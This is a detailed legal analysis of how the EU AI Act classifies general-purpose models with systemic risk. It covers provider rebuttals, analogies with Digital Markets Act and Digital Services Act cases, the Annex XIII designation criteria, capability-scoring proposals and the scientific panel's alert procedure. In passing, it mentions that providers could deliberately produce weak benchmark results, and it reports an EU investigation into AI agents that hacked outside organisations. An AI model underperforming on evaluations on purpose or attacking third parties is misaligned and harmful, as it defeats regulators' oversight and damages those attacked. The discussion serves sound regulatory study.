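A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above the compute threshold can contest the model's classification in the same notification. Under Article 52(2), it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any provider appears to have announced such a rebuttal, and no EU court appears to have ruled on a classification under the Act. The best evidence of how a dispute would go comes from two EU laws on large online platforms, which also use numerical thresholds and have led to several judgments.

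### What the provider has to show

Article 52(2), read literally, covers only the unusual case of a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the European Commission also lets a provider argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities. Otherwise, a company whose model is large but not especially capable could not contest the presumption.

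The literal version of the argument looks hard to win. The Commission doesn't accept mitigations, existing or planned, as a reason to leave the class, because the provider must still keep assessing and managing the underlying risk. So a provider can't rely on content filters or on training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. It might still argue that only one customer can use its model, so harm couldn't spread through other companies' products. But the Commission could call restricted access a mitigation too, since the provider could lift the restriction at any time.

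The provider must produce the evidence, and the Commission will ask whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms, uses the same test, but only as the first of two stages. If a company passes it, the Commission conducts a full investigation before deciding. The guidelines on AI models describe no second stage, so if a provider raises serious but not manifest doubts, its model will probably remain classified as having systemic risk.

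The Commission wants whatever the provider knows at the time about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results, whether actual or forecast (for example, by extrapolating from smaller models). It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, inputs and outputs, context length (how much material it can handle at once) and expected use of tools. These details help the Commission judge whether a forecast is plausible. Unusually good data could make a model more capable than expected from its compute, and a model that scores poorly alone may do much better with a web browser and a code interpreter.

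Since providers should notify before the large pre-training run, most rebuttals will have to rely on forecasts. The Act doesn't clearly allow a company that notifies without arguments to submit them later if its model proves less capable than expected. The company could send the Commission the actual results, but Article 52 doesn't oblige the Commission to treat them as a rebuttal.

### How the Commission decides

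Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond. The provider can also see its file, except for other companies' secrets. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration. The Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the arguments, but Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline for its decision.

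The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it treats the duties as having applied since the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, so on the Commission's approach the presumption holds until the Commission lifts it. This second rule is debatable, because a model that never had high-impact capabilities arguably never met the condition. A provider accused of neglecting its duties while it waited could therefore say that it never had any.

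After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the separate criteria in Annex XIII.

### An example at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

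Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 19 trillion tokens. Training will take about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.9 × 10^13). The company forecasts, from tests on smaller versions, that the model will average 55% on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The best models of 2026 average 90% on the same benchmarks and score above the company's forecast on every one.

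The company's main argument is that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that its model won't match those models in any capability. The company doesn't have to show that its model is harmless, or that an equally capable model would have been unremarkable in 2024.

Its compute figure also helps its case, even though it is more than twice the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was already trained with more compute. If the largest training runs kept growing at their earlier rate, those of mid-2026 would have used roughly 25 to 40 times as much compute as this model's. That is an extrapolation, but the European Commission has said it will consider how well a model's compute indicates that the model is among the most advanced.

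The Commission could challenge the forecast because compute predicts performance poorly and the company might add more reinforcement learning than it planned. In response, the company could describe its post-training plans in detail and promise to send the actual results. It would have to notify the Commission again anyway if the model performed much better than forecast.

The Act doesn't say how many models count as "the most advanced". If the term covers only the top three, the company wins easily. If it covers the 10 to 20 that the JRC's experts had in mind, the result is less certain, because a model 35 points behind the leader could still rank eighteenth. The Commission also compares models as of the time of notification. A company that notifies early therefore has its future model compared with the leading models at that time, although better ones may be out by the time it is released.

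The Act is also unclear on whether a model must match the best models overall or only in a single capability. Suppose this model averages 55% but is forecast to score 88% at finding software vulnerabilities, against 90% for the leaders. The Commission could say that this capability matches those of the most advanced models, and that cyberattacks are one of the risks the Act covers. The company could reply that the Act concerns general-purpose models and so compares them as a whole. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because many systemic risks depend on one particular skill. It would also make rebuttals much harder, since a provider would have to show that its model is behind in every skill that matters. A careful provider would therefore include tests of dangerous skills from the start.

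If the model has no such outlier, the rebuttal ought to succeed, though perhaps not soon. Suppose the company notifies the Commission on 5 October 2026 and begins a 60-day training run two weeks later. The model passes 10^25 FLOP in mid-November, about 43% of the way through the run, and the duties begin. The Commission took 70 days to decide one recent pair of rebuttals under the DMA and 224 days to decide an earlier pair. At the faster pace, the company would be subject to the duties for about a month, and at the slower pace, for about six months.

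### Reassessment after a designation

Reassessment under Article 52(5) is only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4), normally ones below the compute threshold.

| | Rebuttal | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Models that meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), normally by passing the compute threshold | Models designated under Article 52(4) |
| When? | With the notification | At least six months after the designation, or after a decision to maintain it |
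| On what grounds? | The model presents no systemic risk | Objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation |
| What must the Commission do? | Accept or reject the arguments | Take the request into account; it may then reassess the model |

A big fall in the number of users might count as a new reason, and so might a jump in the leading models' capabilities that leaves the designated model far behind. A better analysis of the old evidence wouldn't count. A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has to go to court, and the deadline for that passes long before the six months are over.

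The Act sets out no reassessment procedure for a model that entered the class by passing the compute threshold, even if the model is among the best in 2026 and far behind by 2028. This is odd, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. The provider could ask the Commission informally to remove the model, or hope that the Commission raises the threshold. Reassessment is also unavailable for a model that the Commission designated because its provider failed to notify, since that designation falls under Article 52(1).

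### Rebuttals that worked under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services are important gateways between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a service is such a gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can then try to show that its service is an exception.

In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies for 22 services. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A Game of Hide and Seek* (2024) describes the standard for a rebuttal as high, but four other services met it and got a full investigation: Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising. On 12 February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate any of them.

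Apple argued that Europeans hardly used iMessage compared with its rivals. In one survey cited in the European Commission's *Case DMA.100022 Apple* (2024), 2.5% of people used it as their main messaging service, against 61.3% for WhatsApp. The Commission checked this by questioning messaging companies and business users. It rejected a Luxembourg survey that Apple had cited, because respondents had not been offered iMessage as an answer. An AI provider that leaves out the benchmarks on which its model does well should expect the Commission to treat its evidence similarly.

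Bing also had more than 45 million monthly users, but according to the European Commission's *Cases DMA.100015 Microsoft* (2024), it handled less than 5% of search queries, while Google handled more than 90%. The Commission accepted this as evidence that Bing was not an important gateway. It rejected Microsoft's request to count daily instead of monthly users because it found that measure inconsistent with the law's definition of a user and hard to estimate.

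Apple won again on 5 February 2026, when the European Commission announced that it would not designate Apple Ads and Apple Maps (*Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). Apple had notified the Commission of the two services only ten weeks earlier, and their relative size again played a large part in the decision.

These decisions are encouraging for the company in the example. In each case, a service passed an absolute threshold but avoided designation because it was small compared with the leaders. That argument should be even stronger under the AI Act, because the Act's definition is itself comparative.

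ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its high market value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms. The Commission designated it anyway, and the General Court dismissed its challenge (T-1077/23) on 17 July 2024. The judges noted that TikTok had grown very fast and had soon reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram. They found some errors in the Commission's decision, but none that changed the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. Since a company a small fraction of the leaders' size escaped designation but one half their size did not, the case for an AI model slightly behind the best ones is probably poor.

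### Asking the General Court to annul a decision

The Act has no internal appeal like the re-examination that a medicines company can request from the European Medicines Agency. A provider that loses before the Commission has two months and ten days from receiving the decision to bring an action for annulment before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg. The losing party there can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

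The judges review the Commission's technical assessment but don't redo it. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusions. Within those limits, the Commission has some room for judgement. In the example, the court probably wouldn't decide for itself whether 55% is too low for high-impact capabilities. But it could annul a rejection if the Commission had ignored the tests, misread them or failed to explain which models it used for comparison.

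Opera, a competing browser maker, challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft for Edge, and the case shows most clearly how closely the judges review such decisions. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the action on 2 September 2026. It held that the Commission could rely on Edge's low usage and compare it with other browsers, according to the court's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

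PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* (2026) reports that Microsoft said it didn't fully control Edge because the browser depends on Blink, which a separate project manages. Opera replied that Microsoft could alter Blink, and the judges considered three ways it might do so. They accepted that one Edge feature affected how websites reach users, but said Opera hadn't explained why this gave Microsoft significant influence. So the judges will examine a technical argument in some detail, but the party challenging the decision has to complete the argument itself. They also refused to consider Opera's criticism of the usage data because it came too late. A provider that distrusts the Commission's benchmarks should therefore say so in its first filing.

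In the Opera case, the court held that the Commission must investigate diligently and consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably have obtained. If the same principle applies to AI models, the Commission could not dismiss a provider's forecast while ignoring independent test results that were easy to get. Some challenges succeed. PPC Land reports that on 3 June 2026 the court annulled Meta's designation for Facebook Marketplace but upheld the one for Messenger.

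A competitor could use the Opera judgment to challenge the Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal, since the court agreed that Opera had standing. But Opera could identify a specific loss. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to show its users a list of other browsers, and Opera would probably have been on it. An AI company whose rival escapes some evaluation duties has a weaker claim to be directly and individually affected, and a campaign group's claim would be weaker still.

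By analogy with Apple's latest case, a provider whose rebuttal succeeds probably couldn't sue over an unwelcome remark in the decision. The Commission had decided not to designate iMessage but still classified it as a kind of service that the DMA covers. Apple challenged that classification, and on 8 July 2026 the court declared the complaint inadmissible. The General Court of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the classification alone put no obligations on Apple. A decision rejecting a rebuttal is different because it confirms that the provider's duties apply.

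Apple also failed to use its case to challenge the DMA's interoperability rules, because its designation didn't rest on them. So a provider that sues over a rejection could probably challenge the compute threshold in Article 51 but not the duties in Article 55.

A provider that wins in court might not be freed from its duties at once. If the court annuls a designation under Article 52(4), the model loses its status. But a model above the compute threshold gets its status from Article 51, so if the court annuls the Commission's rejection of the provider's rebuttal, the Commission has to consider the rebuttal again. On the Commission's reading, the duties continue until it accepts the provider's arguments.

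Going to court doesn't suspend a decision either, unless the judges order it, and ByteDance asked for such an order and was refused. Cases can also take years. ByteDance got its judgment about ten months after its designation, but the Opera judgment came more than two and a half years after the decision on Edge. By then an AI model would probably be obsolete, and the ruling would mainly help the provider's later models.

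If the Commission never answers a rebuttal, there is no decision to annul. The provider can instead formally call on the Commission to act and, after two months without a response, sue it for failure to act.

### Disputes over user counts, and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services deal with illegal content and other risks, is less flexible than the DMA. It imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and it has no exception for a service that poses little risk. Companies have therefore disputed the user count or the law itself.

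Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, disputed the Commission's count of its users, arguing that only customers who saw the other sellers' offers should count. On 3 September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all of Zalando's more than 83 million users, because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen those offers. The same reasoning may apply to an AI provider that can't separate the compute that counts towards the threshold from the rest.

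Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that online marketplaces don't pose systemic risks and that the threshold violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The court dismissed the challenge on 19 November 2025, largely because legislators have wide discretion in such matters. Both companies said they would appeal. An AI provider could similarly argue that 10^25 FLOP is a poor measure of risk, but the Amazon judgment suggests it would probably lose.

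On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and had until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). That was nearly three times the threshold, and nobody seriously disputed the number, but the Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is a search engine. It concluded that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web in response to users, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The decision came ten months after OpenAI's disclosure.

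ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) has no effect under the AI Act. It applies to ChatGPT as a service, and the models behind ChatGPT are systemic-risk models only if they meet the conditions in Article 51 of the AI Act. The figure of 159.1 million users by the time of the designation also covers only ChatGPT's search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many people use ChatGPT without searching the web.

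Disputes over user counts are a limited guide to disputes about AI models. A platform's importance depends largely on how many people use it, so a user count comes close to measuring what matters under the law. Training compute is only an input, and the provider mostly controls the tests that show what it produced. For Edge and Bing, by contrast, the Commission could check the companies' figures against an outside web analytics service and get data from rivals.

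Usage data also describe the past. When the Commission assessed Bing, it had three years of search queries, while an AI provider may be describing a model that doesn't exist yet. Even after training, a model may score low only because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities, and later training or better tools can raise the score quickly.

The biggest difference is that a platform like Bing is less important to businesses if nearly everyone uses Google, whereas a model is no less able to help with a cyberattack because a better model exists. The DMA decisions support the company in the example on the law, but they are not evidence that its model is safe. Mistakes are also easier to correct for a platform. If Bing became popular, the Commission could open a new case. But if a provider wins its rebuttal because of a poor forecast and then releases the model as open source, returning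 it to the systemic-risk class won't undo the release.

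## Designating a model that was not notified or falls below the threshold

Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model that the provider should have notified but didn't. Article 52(4) lets it designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, even if the model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It has discretion in both cases, since Article 52 provides that it "may" designate.

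### Models that a provider failed to notify

To designate an unreported model, the Commission mainly has to show that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, because the Act then presumes high-impact capabilities. If a company publishes an open-source model with 200 billion parameters and says it trained on 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can then largely rely on the company's own figures.

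A provider that did not notify the Commission has fewer ways to contest designation than one that did. It has missed its chance to send a rebuttal, and it can't ask for reassessment later. It could still argue, when the Commission hears it before deciding, that its model presents no systemic risk. After that, it would have to go to court.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes this power more broadly than the guidelines do. It includes models that met the requirements without anyone knowing, which could cover a small model found after release to match the best ones. The Commission might then treat the duties as having applied since the model first had those capabilities. But the European Commission ties the duty to notify to compute, and a provider that relied on this would have good grounds to complain if the Commission backdated the duties. Article 52(4) is safer for such a model because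 the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must take seven criteria into account when it designates a model for equivalence. The list is available online as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*.

Points (a) to (c) are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. If the compute is unknown, the Commission can use signs such as the estimated cost and duration of training. These criteria describe what went into a model, so they only predict its capability. They also overlap heavily, since a model trained with little compute must have few parameters, little data or both. Only data quality adds separate information, and it is hard to measure.

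Point (d) covers the model's modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each. It partly describes the model and partly indicates which other models the Commission should compare it with.

Point (e) is the only direct measure of capability. It covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models behind AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as produce text, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. This emphasis makes sense because a model that can spend hours trying out attacks on a network is more dangerous than one that can only describe them. But tools usually belong to the product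 built around a model, so the same model may have a web browser in one product and not in another.

Points (f) and (g) measure reach. Point (f) is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The presumption applies only to point (f), so a model with 10,000 business users isn't automatically classified as having systemic risk. It is unclear whether a business counts if it could use the model through a cloud platform but never does. People can often download an open-source model without registering, so both criteria may undercount the users of some of the most widely distributed models.

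In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring reach by the number of people who interact directly with a model. Large providers would report monthly figures. They see bias as the main danger, for example a political slant that slightly shifts the views of millions of users. A model needn't be especially capable to cause this, and they think it is almost certainly happening already. But they don't find it plausible that reach alone would cause a catastrophe.

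The Commission probably could not designate a popular model with mediocre capabilities on this basis. Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that impact can be enough. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk that fits the definition. On that interpretation, the Commission could not designate a model without high-impact capabilities, however many users it had.

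The Act doesn't weight the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Recital 111 refers only to an "overall assessment" of them. The European Commission can make the criteria more precise or update them through delegated acts.

The recital also makes it less clear what a model has to be equivalent to. Article 51(1)(b) refers to high-impact capabilities, which means the level of the most advanced models. The recital refers to the capabilities or impact "captured by the set threshold", which could mean those of any model just above 10^25 FLOP. The difference is now large, since Llama 3.1 405B passed the threshold in 2024 and is far behind the best models of 2026. Recitals can't override articles in EU law, so the Commission should expect to have to prove that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

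### An efficient model at 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a model with 60 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, including many publicly available outputs of another company's much larger model. The training compute totals about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the threshold, so the company does not have to notify the Commission. The model then proves very good at cyberattacks and sells well.

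| Criterion | What the Commission finds | Does it support designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 60 billion | No |
| (b) Data | 11 trillion tokens of unusually high quality | Somewhat |
| (c) Compute | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| (d) Modalities | Text and code | Neutral |
| (e) Evaluations | 72% on general benchmarks (best models: 90%); 87% on finding and exploiting software flaws (best models: 90%); works alone for hours with a browser and a code interpreter | Yes for cyber, no overall |
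| (f) Market reach | 14,000 registered business users in the EU | Yes |
| (g) End-users | 6 million registered | Yes |

The low figures for parameters and compute mostly reflect the same fact, and they matter less once there are good tests of what the model can do, so counting the rows isn't enough to decide whether to designate the model.

Article 52 doesn't list what a designation decision must contain. But the Commission has to give reasons that a court can check, so it would need to explain at least:

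- why the model is general-purpose, and which versions the decision covers;
- which models it counts as the most advanced, and when it made the comparison;
- what it found on each of the seven criteria, and where the figures came from;
- why the cyber results outweigh the low compute and the weaker general scores;
- what systemic risk follows, and how it could spread through other companies' products;
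- why the company's objections didn't change its mind.

The company's strongest argument is probably that its model is 18 points behind on general benchmarks. As with rebuttals, it is unclear whether one outstanding skill is enough, but this time the Commission has to make the case. The company could also object that the 87% result measures a system rather than the model alone, because the testers gave the model tools. That objection is weaker because point (e) expressly includes tools.

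A subtler objection is that the evidence on reach and the evidence on cyberattacks concern different risks. The 14,000 businesses may use the model to answer customers' emails, and an attacker needs access to only one copy. The Commission could reply that a systemic risk must by definition be able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and that wide use helps to show this. That seems right, but the Commission would still need evidence of the cyber risk itself. A decision based on well-documented cyber tests would have a reasonable chance in court, and a much better one than a decision based mainly on popularity.

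### Scoring models by capability

Two studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) suggest how the Commission could make such comparisons more systematic. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) uses four broad abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

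Their method uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability each question requires. The model under test then answers the questions, and its score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. When scoring one ability, the method leaves out questions that are harder in some other respect, so that a failure isn't due to something else. It then either averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold, or requires a pass in most of the abilities.

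Burden and colleagues illustrated this with existing results for 15 language models. OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33, GPT-4o 3.90 and Llama 3.1 405B 3.73. A model with 32 billion parameters, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1, averaged 4.40. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The distilled model scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold and has almost 13 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that a compute threshold can miss capable distilled models.

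However, the framework only assesses whether a model is general-purpose, not whether it has systemic risk, and the experts didn't settle on a threshold. GPT-4o's average would fall just short of 4.0, one of the thresholds they discuss, although few people would deny that GPT-4o is general-purpose. The top levels of the scale are also hard to calibrate. The experts would like each level to correspond to the share of people who can solve a question, but checking a level that one person in 100,000 reaches would require about 100,000 test-takers. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

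Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, come closer to what the Commission needs for a designation. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models. A model's overall score is the weighted sum of its four results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 3.27 for difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval).

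The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. If GPT-4o is the reference model, the cutoff is 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52 and would fall below the cutoff despite its training compute, while Qwen2.5-72B, with less than a fifth of the parameters, scored 1.11 and would exceed it.

The ranking changed little when the experts removed any one benchmark. But a faulty test can make a strong model score poorly. In their trial, DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Providers could produce a similar result on purpose, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result should prevail. They also recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months, and they thought HumanEval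 might already be too easy by May 2025.

Neither method would detect the example model's skill at cyberattacks, because none of the four abilities or four benchmarks is specific to cyberattacks. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability scores with benchmarks for particular dangers such as cyber offence, but describes those benchmarks as still in development. For now, the Commission could use a general score to help choose which small models to examine, but it would still need tests for specific dangers.

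### Biological models

The Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. They judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that other researchers doubt such tools add much real-world risk.

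Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models requires a model to generate language, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 therefore escapes meaningful regulation under the Act. They want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3. The guidelines leave some room for this, because a model that fails the rule of thumb can exceptionally still count as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. It is debatable whether many tasks within protein design would qualify.

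They give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens imply only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which anyone can download, would then be far below even the rule of thumb's 10^23 FLOP.

### Is the discretion worth having?

The main argument for a discretionary power is that training compute alone is an inadequate measure of systemic risk. The European Commission notes that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). These need not increase training compute. The power also gives developers less reason to stop training just below the threshold, for example at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, to avoid the rules.

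The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold creates uncertainty for companies. They can calculate a model's compute before training, but they can't be sure whether the Commission will find the model equivalent to the best. Article 52 provides no transition period after a designation, so a small developer might suddenly have to run evaluations that larger companies had months to plan.

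Proving a case also takes time. The Commission needed ten months to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, although nobody seriously disputed the number of users. Equivalence would be harder to prove, and the most advanced models would keep improving during the investigation, so a model that matched them at the start might no longer do so at the end. If the model were open source, people could also download it while the investigation continued.

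The Commission is a political body as well as a regulator. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called for pacing frontier models. A designated company could cite such statements as a sign that the decision was political. The Commission could also come under pressure to spare a European developer. Because the criteria have no weights, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the Commission had treated two similar models alike.

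These are good reasons for the Commission to publish its tests and comparison models in advance, but weak reasons to give up its power to designate such models. Without that power, the example model would probably stay outside the systemic-risk rules no matter how dangerous it turned out to be.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a designation under either power, although an unannounced one would be hard to spot without the public list. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. This is the Commission's first big enforcement case, but it probably won't show how the Commission would apply Annex XIII, because those companies' leading models are very likely above the compute threshold.

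## How the scientific panel raises a qualified alert

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold only if it knows about the model. Providers have no duty to report such models, and the AI Office has few staff to search for them. The Act therefore lets the scientific panel bring a model to the AI Office's attention by issuing a qualified alert. Article 90 sets out the grounds for an alert, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) (the panel regulation) sets out most of the procedure.

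### Who sits on the panel

The Commission called for candidates in June 2025 but appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The systemic-risk duties had taken effect ten months earlier, and nobody could raise a qualified alert during those months.

The panel has 60 members, the most the regulation allows. At least 48 must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and 49 are, according to the European Commission's list, last updated on 5 November 2026. Liechtenstein is the only one of these countries without a member, which the rules allow if no suitable candidate applies. The other 11 members include nationals of Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Most members work at universities, and some have studied how to classify models. For example, Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi each co-wrote one of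 the JRC studies on scoring models by capability.

Panel members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They recommend a chair and a vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

During their term, panel members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists no exceptions to this rule, so a literal reading would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot. The panel regulation is more sensible because it seems to cover only relationships that could affect a member's independence.

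Past ties to AI companies don't disqualify anyone from the panel, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, could join. Candidates had to declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancies, advisory posts and research funding in the field over the previous five years. The Commission publishes these declarations. A ban on recent employees would have made the panel look more independent, but it would have excluded people who know how the leading companies test their models.

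### From suspicion to alert

*Article 90* allows the panel to raise a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level (point (a)) or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk class (point (b)). The alert must give a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add any other information it considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

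Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the Commission. Issuing one takes a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes out of 60, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The Commission says this requirement is justified by the consequences an alert could have for a provider.

The panel's rules of procedure could complicate the count. They must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel used this method for alerts, a few active members might be enough to approve one. The provider could then question whether 31 experts had decided to raise the alert, so an explicit vote would be safer.

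The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert later. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 to demand information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which has no veto. The panel's secretariat then appoints a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

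The two-week limit covers only the AI Office's decision whether to act on an alert, and it starts only when the alert is complete. The office can ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation doesn't limit how often the office can do this. It also doesn't expressly require the office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, even though the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's less formal requests for information.

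### Getting evidence from a provider

Suppose panel members are worried about the efficient model described earlier, which was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and performs almost as well as the best models at cyberattacks. They can test the public version and read other people's research, but they can't see the provider's own test results or find out how many businesses have registered to use the model.

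To get such information, a rapporteur can ask the AI Office to question the provider. At least 20 members, a third of the panel, must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing its task and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office processes the request within two weeks of receiving a complete file and weighs it against the provider's trade secrets. If the Office finds the request necessary and proportionate, it "may" prepare the formal demand to the provider, but the regulation does not require it to.

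When panel members start an alert themselves, they may have no rapporteur, and only a rapporteur can make the formal request that obliges the AI Office to consider questioning the provider. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, but the regulation doesn't oblige it to appoint one for an alert it didn't ask for. Without a rapporteur, even 60 experts would have no formal way to make the AI Office consider questioning the provider except by issuing the alert.

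If the provider does answer, only the rapporteur and the contributors can see the material, for a limited time and under confidentiality safeguards. If there are two contributors, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would have to come from members who hadn't seen the provider's documents. These members would have to rely on their colleagues' account, which the confidentiality rules may restrict. Limiting access protects trade secrets, but it makes a majority harder to reach when the best evidence is confidential.

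Raising an alert can also take months. Suppose the rapporteur files a request on 11 January 2027 and the AI Office approves it after two weeks. If the provider then takes four weeks to answer, the rapporteur takes three to write the alert and the panel takes one to vote, the alert reaches the AI Office on 22 March. The office has until 5 April to decide whether to act. The whole process takes 12 weeks, and the regulation sets time limits only for the AI Office's two decisions, which account for four of them.

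In an urgent case, the panel would probably do better to skip the request. It needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so it could vote on the basis of public tests and leave the AI Office to get the documents. However, the AI Office could more easily close an alert backed by less evidence.

The panel can also hold hearings with companies, researchers and other outsiders. The table shows how many members each step requires and who else has to agree.

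| Step | Members needed | Who else decides? |
|---|---|---|
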